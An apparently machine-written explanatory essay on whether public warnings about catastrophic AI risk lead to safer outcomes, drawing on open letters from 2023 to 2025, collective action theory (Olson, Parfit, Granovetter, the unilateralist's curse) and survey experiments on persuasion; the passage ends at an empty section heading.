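# Public communication about AI risk as a collective good: whether spreading awareness of catastrophic risk changes outcomes

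## What is claimed, and the steps between a warning and a safer outcome

Public communication about AI risk is the effort to warn people outside the field about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have given this warning in open letters, books, interviews and videos. Much of that effort rests on the assumption that a public that knows of the danger will get governments and companies to reduce it.

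In its strongest form, the claim is that one more person who posts, signs or marches changes almost nothing, but that when millions of people know and care about the danger, politicians can no longer leave the matter to the companies, and the companies can no longer treat it as a topic for specialists. If both then act, everyone gains. The lower risk is a collective good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it. Public awareness is also a collective good, but only to the extent that it lowers the risk.

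*Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the claim most bluntly, saying that governments "moved because people demanded action" and that mass sentiment was "the forcing function". Its examples include the Paris Agreement of 2015, which it credits to Fridays for Future, Extinction Rebellion and the wider environmental movement. The two named groups began in 2018, too late to have contributed, though the example may still hold because the wider movement is much older. Public concern and government action often increase together, so anyone who credits the concern for the action has to show at least that the concern came first.

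### The chain

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give a short version of how the process is supposed to run. Communication raises the political salience of AI, salience creates "policy demand", and policy demand leads to regulation. There are further steps at both ends. A person has to hear a warning and believe it before ranking it against other problems, and a law has to change what developers do before any danger falls. With those steps added, the chain looks like this:

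| Stage | Meaning | How the chain can break here |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of a risk and being able to name it | The person takes it for science fiction |
| Belief | Thinking the risk real, with some rough sense of how likely it is | The person thinks it real but distant, and does not worry |
| Concern | Saying, when asked, that one is worried about the risk | Other worries come first |
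| Salience | How high the issue ranks among everything a person wants government to deal with | The person does nothing that a politician could notice |
| Political demand | Votes, calls, letters, donations and marches that press officials to act | Opponents press harder, or the demand names no measure |
| Policy | Laws, treaties, rules and public spending | The rule misses the dangerous systems, or nobody enforces it |
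| Developers' conduct | What AI companies in fact build, test and release | The danger comes from something the companies did not change, or from a developer abroad |
| Outcome | A lower chance of catastrophe | Nobody can observe it |

A hypothetical nurse in Ohio has read that well-known scientists fear AI could kill everyone, and she names AI when someone asks her what might end humanity. She thinks the scientists may be right and puts the chance at one in ten within her children's lifetime. She tells a pollster that she is very worried. When he asks what the government should deal with, she puts AI third, a high rank for any issue, after health care costs and local schools, and in November she votes for the candidate with the better plan for hospitals.

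This voter is aware of AI risk, believes it is real, is concerned about it and even finds it fairly salient, and her vote is sensible. A vote is a single choice across many issues, and it tends to follow the voter's top priority. If neither candidate has mentioned AI, she couldn't vote on it even if it were hers. Her senator also can't tell from the election result that she fears AI. If she called his office, he would learn of it, and her concern would become political demand.

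Even awareness, the first step in the chain, is hard to measure. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed Americans on the subject since December 2022, asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware, but treats "technology" as too vague to count. The question is open-ended to avoid prompting respondents. Commenters objected that someone who knows the AI warnings well but thinks three other causes are more likely would be recorded as unaware. The opposite error is also possible, since someone can list AI third while thinking the chance of it causing extinction is close to zero. The question therefore measures a mixture of awareness and belief, and the Observatory concedes that its method is rough.

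A warning works by this route only if all eight steps hold, so its chance of working is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps held. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the product is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. At 70 per cent, it is below 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real steps are matters of degree, but they illustrate why good evidence for two or three steps is not enough to show that a warning is likely to work.

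The calculation covers only the full route, and there are shorter ones. A legislator may read a book and draft a bill without her voters paying attention to the issue. The head of a company may become alarmed, or its engineers may refuse to do certain work. Advocates who talk about "the public" often have these shorter routes in mind as well. It helps to distinguish them from the full route, because a warning that persuades forty officials doesn't need mass awareness.

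Researchers can judge a road-safety campaign by counting deaths each year, but a catastrophe from AI either happens or does not. Suppose that public warnings cut the risk over some period from 10 per cent to 5. The probability that the period passes quietly then rises from 0.90 to 0.95, so a quiet period favours the view that the warnings worked by a ratio of only about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A catastrophe would favour the opposite view by 2 to 1, but there might be no one left to use that evidence.

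All the evidence therefore concerns earlier steps: what people believe after hearing a warning, which issues they rank first, what laws legislatures pass and how companies respond. Judging whether the companies' conduct improves safety depends on technical arguments about what makes AI dangerous, so two people who agree on every political fact can still disagree about whether a given law made anyone safer.

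### The public warnings, 2023 to 2025

The run of open letters began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The laboratories were to use the time to develop shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Besides extinction, the letter covers propaganda, lost jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization".

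The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Kahn (2023) reported on it for *Fortune* on 29 March. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The count later reached 31,810. O'Brien (2025) recalls in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that none of the major AI companies heeded the call, and that Musk was quietly founding an AI company of his own at the time. In the letter's defence, *Effective AI Outreach* argues that it shifted the Overton window, the range of positions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric, and so helped to put AI risk on the agenda of governments.

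On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which was much easier to sign than the pause letter of two months earlier. In its single sentence, the signatories declare that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has no addressee and requests no particular measure, which probably helps explain who signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the kind of laboratory that the pause letter had addressed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

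The center wanted to open up discussion, because people found it difficult to voice fears of this kind, and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who had kept such fears private could now see hundreds of colleagues admit to them, and could assume that those colleagues saw it too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

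Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, every person on Earth will die. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. They wrote it for general readers and hope that "enough key decision-makers and regular people" will treat the danger as real. They want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence.

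A dispute about tone lay behind the book. According to the reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten, incrementalists think a moderate message preserves opportunities in universities, industry and government. MIRI's people think the public is tired of cautious phrasing and might rise up against AI if someone made the case bluntly. Each camp also happens to believe the message it considers prudent, so neither has had to choose between candour and tactics.

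The book's website includes a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where readers can pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The organisers explain that large marches can be very powerful, while small ones "can send the wrong message". MIRI recommends the pledge to its own supporters, telling them "you can be sure your presence will count". The pledge is unusually explicit that one person's participation is worthwhile only if many others join. At the end of May 2026 the counter stood at 1,056, which gives some idea of how hard it is to recruit that many people.

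On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute had sought signatories from across the political spectrum. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. O'Brien describes Bannon and Beck as part of an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's political movement. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures within the month, and the total later passed 134,000.

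Not everyone who signed the text interpreted it the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This makes it harder to treat the signatures as political demand, because thousands of people may have signed the same sentence but wanted different laws.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. He had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, because competition leaves each of them afraid to slow down. In 2023 his institute had asked the laboratories to act, with governments stepping in only if they did not. By 2025 he had mostly given up on voluntary restraint, and the institute wanted public consent before the technology was built at all.

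### Who does the communicating

Researchers such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell mostly influence whether people believe a warning, since a listener who cannot judge the technical argument can still judge who is making it. The heads of AI companies have similar authority but also a conflict of interest, because they sell the technology they warn about. O'Brien notes that the companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes the products more marketable, so a sceptical listener may hear the warning as an advertisement. Employees have less to gain from raising the alarm and more to lose. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 statement, and employees published their own letter in 2026.

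Awareness depends more on journalists and video makers, because few people go looking for an open letter. The Associated Press, Fox, CNBC and the *Guardian* all covered the superintelligence statement. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video about the statement and asked viewers to sign it.

Advocacy groups are mainly responsible for turning public concern into political demands. MIRI asks supporters to contact their representatives and press for an international pause on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. PauseAI US, a grassroots group with the same goal, held a rally of close to 100 people in front of the Capitol. De Simone adds in *A future worth fighting for* that dozens of citizens from 18 states met their members of Congress in conjunction with the rally. A representative can more easily overlook a rally of that size than a meeting with even one constituent.

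Some of these groups also encourage people with no official role to talk about AI risk. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises them to start with something the other person already cares about, such as the environment or public safety, and to avoid sounding as if their concerns come from science fiction.

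## Why one voice counts for little and many can count for much

Someone who believes the warnings and hears that she should call her representative may still decide not to. If enough other people call, she gets the safer world whether or not she does. If too few call, her one call won't make up the difference. The call would take an hour, so she skips it. This is free riding, leaving others to provide a collective good because one benefits anyway. People can free ride without being callous or doubting the danger.

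### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) built a general theory on this kind of reasoning. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily contribute to something they all want, even if they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists had usually assumed that people with a common interest would pursue it together, much as one person pursues her own. Olson's test case is the state. Almost everyone gains from law and order, and patriotism is a powerful motive, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

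Olson's condition for one member to provide a collective good alone is F > C/V, where V is what the good is worth to the whole group, F is her share of that worth and C is the cost. In other words, her own benefit must exceed the entire cost. A warning buys only a better chance of a good outcome, so it needs a version with probabilities. Let Δp be the amount by which one person's effort raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and c what the effort costs her. Let b be what avoiding catastrophe is worth to her, and B what it is worth to everyone together. The effort pays for her if

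Δp × b > c

and it pays for everyone together if

Δp × B > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman spends ten hours on calls and letters, at a cost of $200 in lost time. She lives in a country of 300 million people, each of whom values avoiding catastrophe at $10 million, and her effort raises the chance of avoiding it by one in a trillion. The expected gain is a thousandth of a cent for her and $3,000 for the country, fifteen times the cost. To break even, she would need to raise the chance by 1 in 50,000 if only her own gain counts, but by just 1 in 15 trillion if the whole country's does. If everyone benefits equally, the ratio between these two thresholds is the number of people who benefit, whatever the dollar values.

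In a small group the two conditions are much closer together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proposed rule would cost each of five companies $2 billion, and that a $100 million campaign has a one in ten chance of blocking it. Each company's expected gain is $200 million, so any one of them would fund the whole campaign even if the other four paid nothing. Olson calls such a group "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone but each notices whether the others pay, so the group may or may not act. In a "latent" group, such as taxpayers or consumers, nobody notices when one member gives nothing. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost themselves, and organising gets more expensive.

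Olson cites a congressional index of lobbying from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Many trade associations were small, and 153 of the 421 in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. These counts fit Olson's theory that small groups organise more easily, but they don't prove it, because businesses also have more money than most groups and deal more directly with regulators. Olson did not think that business always wins. An industry is a small group, but business as a whole is a "latent" one, so large that its members have little incentive to contribute voluntarily, and about 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half of its money. On this view, AI companies should find it easy to act together against a rule that hurts them all, and harder when a rule hurts some and helps others.

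Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson explains this by "selective incentives", which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for people who don't. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's lobbying power was a by-product. Friendship and reputation can also serve as selective incentives, but mainly in groups small enough for people to know each other, which is why Olson expected large movements to succeed as federations of small ones. A local campaign group offers its members company, and an author who warns of catastrophe may sell books, while people who stay silent get neither benefit.

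Olson also considered whether mass media could create that kind of pressure in a large group. He thought it might over time, but a group must organise before it can pay for the publicity, and it may need the publicity to organise. A few rich or very committed donors can fund the publicity first, but they then bear far more than their share of the cost. Olson expected this too, and called it the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

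Olson thought that his theory offered little insight into philanthropic lobbies, and much of the campaigning about AI is on behalf of strangers and future generations. In a footnote he also allows an exception for movements whose members expect a benefit that is "incalculably large or probably infinite", since even a minuscule increase in the chance of such a benefit could outweigh one person's sacrifice. He had utopias in mind, but survival looks similar to someone who thinks that everyone will otherwise die. Few people treat their own survival as infinitely valuable, though, since they accept small risks of death in everyday activities such as driving to work.

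The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, that thesis is false. In laboratory games where each player can keep her money or put it into a pot that benefits everybody, players typically put in about half at first, though contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds. Organizers of a movement can therefore expect more volunteers at the start than Olson's theory predicts, but should worry about keeping them.

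### What a small chance is worth

Olson claimed that his argument also holds for unselfish people. In his example, a man who fights a flood with a pail lowers the water, but so slightly that even the people he is trying to help would think him a crank. If Olson is right, the second formula is irrelevant, because a rational altruist would spend her time where it makes a noticeable difference.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981) shows what is wrong with the comparison, using the example of an American presidential election in which one vote has an estimated 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. The country then had 200 million people, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is the average benefit per person times 200 million, divided by 100 million, or twice the average benefit. Voting is therefore worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit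 the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up to vote. In a larger country, one vote would be less likely to decide the election but more people would benefit, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Parfit grants that a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person may not be worth considering. He then asks whether a nuclear engineer may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people, and most of us think she should not.

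He later made this point in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Another of the five mistakes is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. If four people can save a hundred lives without help, a fifth who joins them adds nothing, though her equal share would be twenty lives. She would do better to save ten people elsewhere. Likewise, dividing the effect of the 2025 superintelligence statement by its 134,000 signatures doesn't show what one signature achieved, because that depends on what would have happened without that signature.

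A further mistake is to look only at single acts. Suppose a senator will change his mind if 1,000 people call, and 1,500 do. He would have changed it without any one of those calls, but together they changed it. The remaining two mistakes are to ignore very small effects on very many people, and to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Parfit imagines many wounded men in a desert and many donors with a pint of water each. If the donors pour their pints into one cart, less water evaporates and every man gets more, although each pint gives each man only a drop. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable. The case for public warnings mostly doesn't depend on those arguments, because a call to a senator probably does nothing but has a small chance of mattering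 a great deal. As Parfit points out, it isn't plausible that a very tiny chance is no chance.

*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) develops the point about elections into a theory of why people vote. Its typical voter cares about herself and somewhat about others, and in a large electorate her concern for others outweighs her self-interest in the decision to vote. *Voting is Rational After All* (Naked Capitalism, 2008), by one of the three, explains why. The chance of deciding an election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, while the total benefit is proportional to the population, so the expected benefit of a vote approaches a constant rather than zero. *Counting how votes count*, in Science News, summarises the condition: the payoff must grow at least as fast as the chance of casting the decisive vote shrinks.

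Whether that condition holds depends on how close the contest is. In a simple majority vote, the chance that one vote is decisive is about f/N, where N is the number of voters and f is the forecast's probability density at a winning margin of zero. Suppose there are 100 million voters and the forecast is typically wrong by 8 percentage points. If the forecast is a tie, f is about 5 and the chance is 1 in 20 million. If the forecast is a lead of 20 points, the chance is about 1 in 460 million, some twenty times lower. Someone who campaigns for a treaty that no government would consider is much less likely to be decisive than a voter in either election, unless she is aiming for an earlier step, such as a first hearing in a committee.

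A small chance of tipping a result therefore justifies the effort if the result is in real doubt, the benefit reaches very many people, the effort is more likely to help than to harm, and the same hours would not do more good elsewhere. In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman argues that voting fails the last condition. He writes that a vote "almost certainly will not affect the well-being of others" and that an hour of volunteer work would almost certainly do more good. The first claim is true, but an act that almost certainly achieves nothing can still have a large expected value. The second is a stronger objection, because volunteering will sometimes do more good than a vote does in expectation.

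A more basic objection is that we should ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities altogether, a proposal that Barrington (2022) discusses in *Deontological decision theory* and calls discounting. Discounting solves several problems. For instance, it lets people with absolute moral rules act at all, since almost any act has some minute chance of breaking one. A one-in-a-trillion effect on the risk of catastrophe would fall below most cut-offs. But a cut-off gives different answers depending on how one divides up the acts. Under a cut-off, a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster would all do nothing, although together they might very well avert it. Someone who accepts a cut-off could apply it to the campaign as a whole, and most individual callers would then meet it.

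### How voices depend on each other

In the theory of Edlin and colleagues, voters partly replace one another. When turnout falls, a tie becomes more likely, so voting becomes more worthwhile for those who remain, which keeps turnout at a reasonable level. By contrast, each person who speaks out about an unusual danger often makes it easier for the next person to do so.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) described this with thresholds. A person's threshold for joining a riot is how many others she would have to see join before she did. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the next sees two and joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks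 a window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow, and he riots alone. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would describe the first crowd as a violent mob and the second as an orderly public with one troublemaker, but at least one description would be wrong, because the crowds differ in only one person's threshold.

A crowd that is far more willing to act can still achieve less. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each will join as soon as one other person does, but nobody will go first. A campaign's success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how much the public cares.

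Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give campaigners a reason to doubt that any single post might start a cascade. When they added a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour, the outcome became less sensitive to the exact thresholds and easier to predict. Someone with a threshold of 2, who normally waits for two others to riot, will occasionally join when there is only one, and this closes the gap in thresholds that stopped the cascade. In such a population, how willing many people are to join matters more than whether one particular person is present.

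The economist Thomas Schelling developed a similar model at about the same time. His main finding, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, was that there may be several equilibria, so the same people can settle at low or high participation. The model's applications include applause, jaywalking and bank runs. For a movement, this means years of effort may leave participation where it started, but if a push gets participation past the tipping point, it may stay high after the push stops. Slee (2012) criticizes such models in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* and reports that they became one of the strongest influences on debates about the Arab Spring. One problem is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and afterwards one can always find a set of thresholds that fits what happened.

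To explain why people wait until enough others have spoken, the economist Timur Kuran argues that many already hold the opinion but hide it, which he calls preference falsification. His main case is Eastern Europe in 1989. Citizens who disliked their governments said in public that they supported them, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. When some began to protest, it became safer for others to join, and regimes that had looked stable fell within months, surprising even dissidents. An AI researcher who fears looking foolish, or a legislator who fears seeming like a crank, may be in a milder version of this position. However, Kuran's mechanism can only bring out opinions that people already hold. If anonymous surveys show that officials who keep quiet about AI risk are unworried, a bold speaker has no hidden concern to bring out among them. People in safety circles may also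 be hiding the view that the warnings go too far.

People may fail to act even when they are willing and their friends know it. Michael Chwe, who studied how people coordinate, gives an example with four people, each of whom will protest only if at least three do. Each knows only whether his own friends are willing. Suppose first that they form a square, each friends with the two people beside him. Everyone then knows of three willing people, counting himself. But nobody knows whether his friends also know of three, so nobody can rely on them to turn up, and all four stay at home. Now suppose that three of the four are all friends with one another, and the fourth is friends with only one of them. There are still four friendships, but each of the three knows that the other two are willing, and knows that they know it. This common knowledge, which the people in the square lack, lets the three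 protest.

This is why a televised statement or a published list of names can show people that others share their concern in a way that the same number of private conversations cannot. The 2023 extinction statement was meant to do this. A poll that finds wide concern can do it too, if people hear about the poll and know that others have heard about it.

A pledge to march once 100,000 people have made the same pledge removes the fear of turning up alone, but people can still free ride. Olson considered a similar scheme and concluded that a person has no reason to pledge unless the scheme requires everyone to join or her own pledge decides whether it goes ahead. And if everyone must join, each person can hold out for a bribe.

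In the 1980s the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver asked how many contributors a movement needs at the start. Oliver's *Paradox of Group Size* contrasts Olson's prediction that large groups will fail with empirical studies that found the opposite, and remarks that when theory conflicts with research, the theory is usually at fault. Larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. If providing the good for many people costs no more than providing it for a few, a large population is also more likely to contain a critical mass, meaning a few people with enough interest and money to provide it for everyone. AI safety is a good of this kind, because a safeguard that protects eight million people can protect eight billion at no extra cost.

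Marwell and Oliver also distinguish goods by how much each further contribution adds. With some goods, the early contributions achieve the most, so even one voice can matter. The first expert to help a legislator draft a bill probably matters more than the fiftieth, and later volunteers are tempted to leave the work to those already doing it. With other goods, such as a march, one voice changes almost nothing because contributions achieve little until there are many. The first thousand marchers may only make the cause look weak until another fifty thousand join them.

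### Whether awareness is a collective good

A lower risk of catastrophe is a collective good. Knowledge of the risk is nearly one too, because it is hard to withhold from anyone once it is public.

Attention is limited, however. A voter who moves AI from fifth to third place among her concerns moves two other issues down. Television news has a fixed number of minutes and a legislature a fixed number of days, so a campaign that draws attention to AI takes some away from pandemics, housing or the climate. B in the second formula should include those losses as well as the gain in safety. The losses are comparatively small if AI is as dangerous as the campaigners think, but the public debate is about whether it is.

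Some people think the warnings are wrong. Olson observes in a footnote that a public good for one group can be a "public bad" for another, as a tariff is for the consumers who pay it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero expects mass alarm to slow medical research, raise prices and give other countries a lead. She can't opt out of those effects any more than she could opt out of any added safety, so for her public awareness is a collective harm. She also faces a free-rider problem if she wants to argue back, although companies that share her view do not. The term "collective good" therefore describes who receives the effects, whether or not they are good.

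Someone who takes the danger seriously may face the same uncertainty about whether a particular message will help. Suppose the woman with ten hours to spend has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a trillion and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain to the country falls from $3,000 to $600, still above her cost of $200. At 52 to 48 it falls to $120, and the effort is not worthwhile. Small chances of doing harm matter as well as small chances of doing good, because both are multiplied by hundreds of millions of people.

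### The unilateralist's curse

People judge such odds differently, and each can speak without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases where several people all want what is best for everyone, and each can take a step alone and will do so if she judges its value to be positive. The most optimistic person then decides for all. For example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 to provide some hunting and a reminder of home. Many others could have done so and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

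In their model the step has a true value V, and each of N people sees V plus a random error of her own. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person wrongly acts on a harmful idea is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the step is harmful, with V = −1, a single person wrongly judges it beneficial 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 82 per cent in a group of ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the group's average opinion may be quite accurate.

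Suppose ten organisations are each considering an advertisement so lurid that it would make legislators dismiss the whole subject. Nine decide against it, but one runs it. The other nine cannot take it back, and legislators may not distinguish between the organisations. The curse is weaker for ordinary warnings, because one more sober letter doesn't commit the other speakers or drown them out. It applies most to acts that are hard to reverse and that affect how people see everyone on the same side, such as a false claim that becomes famous or an act of violence.

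The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form, in which any one party can block an action that requires everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. A voluntary pause by all AI laboratories has the same structure, because one laboratory that sincerely believes the pause is a mistake can end it for the rest.

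"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people who could each take or block an initiative alone should become less ready to do so, until the group would no longer be expected to take too many or too few initiatives. They can pool their information first. If that is impossible, each can ask what the initiative would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group, just as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the winner having probably overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, a person in a group of two should act only if she puts the value above 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold is one standard deviation.

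This advice fits badly with the cascade. The first person to act in Granovetter's crowd is also the most likely to be making a mistake, but if everybody defers to the silent majority, the group will never find out that the majority was only waiting for someone to go first. The calculation depends on the assumption that the others have judged the question for themselves and acted on their judgement. Where people hide what they think, as Kuran describes, their silence is weak evidence of whether a warning would do harm. Someone considering a drastic warning would have to ask them in private.

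## Whether hearing about catastrophic AI risk changes what people believe

None of these models explains how people come to be worried. A warning can only start or strengthen a movement if some people who hear it come to think the danger is more likely. Since December 2022, researchers have tested this mostly by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is, showing them an article, a video or an argument, and asking again. Estimates usually rise, but how much they rise depends a lot on how the researchers ask.

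### Asking the same people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory ran one of the earliest such studies within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so its results are dated. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and divided them into ten surveys of 50. Participants read or watched real media items, such as a 500-word explainer from Vox or a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears. Before and after, they answered the Observatory's question about the three most likely causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century.

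The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports that an average of 40 per cent of participants newly named AI or ranked it higher, with a range of 26 to 64 per cent across items. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised this estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did, and women's estimates rose more than men's.

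The rise in awareness is the less impressive of these results. People who have just read that AI could wipe out humanity will tend to mention AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction because it is fresh in their minds, just as they would mention volcanoes after reading about volcanoes. More than nine in ten participants had not named AI before the warning, and most of them still did not name it a few minutes afterward.

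The Existential Risk Observatory also counted only increases as effects, and grouped people whose estimates fell with people whose estimates didn't change. Under this rule, even an article with no effect would seem to persuade some readers, because some people give a higher number the second time by chance. The average change of 6.8 points avoids this problem, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much of it came from the articles and how much from answering the same question twice in a survey that was plainly about AI and extinction. Participants who guess what a researcher hopes to find often give that answer, which psychologists call a demand effect.

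For a pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, read one of four short texts on AI risk and then asked whether the reading had changed their level of concern. They could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned", and 79 per cent chose one of those three. Wilson never asked how concerned they had been beforehand, so he measured only whether they thought their concern had changed. He also had no comparison group that read something else. His conclusion that public concern is "highly tractable" may be right, but people would probably have given similar answers to please him even if the texts had not changed their concern.

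### Adding a comparison

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found much smaller changes in 2024. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. It asked how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. One of the arguments, also published in the group's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and, because the systems are so capable, lose control of the future to them.

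In the large poll, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent kept them the same. The average rose by about 1.3 points, from 24. Under the Observatory's counting rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments persuaded a fifth of the public and left out the 15 per cent who lowered their estimates.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The dummy guards against demand effects better than an ordinary control group would, because its readers could also guess what the researchers were looking for. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, which AI Impacts took as "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But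 eight of the ten real arguments raised estimates more often than the dummy did, which is roughly what one would expect if content matters somewhat. With only about 45 readers per argument, the ranking could also be largely due to chance.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Participants who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select exactly the same number twice. Participants who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because a button for "less than 1 per cent" made that answer seem acceptable. If the format can shift estimates that much, many people are probably making up a number on the spot, and a rise of a few points may not mean that a settled belief has changed.

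Randomised experiments with larger samples give stronger evidence that one-sided messages change attitudes. A May 2024 survey experiment split about 3,000 Americans into three groups. All three read a short definition of AI. One group also read a roughly 400-word mock news article on AI's benefits, and another read one on its risks. On scales from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on society by 0.80 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits improved expectations by only 0.40 and did not change support for regulation.

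However, the article on risks dealt mainly with jobs, health care, surveillance and schools, so the experiment mostly tested warnings about everyday harms. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it kept people who would have rushed through one. This made the groups less comparable than they were after random assignment.

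Very short warnings have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) reports an experiment in which some participants read a one-sentence warning that AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among them, 59 per cent among people who read a hopeful sentence and 58 per cent among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

*Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people. Warnings about catastrophic AI risk raised readers' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. It is harder to tell how large this effect is and whether it lasts.

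### How large the changes are, and how long they last

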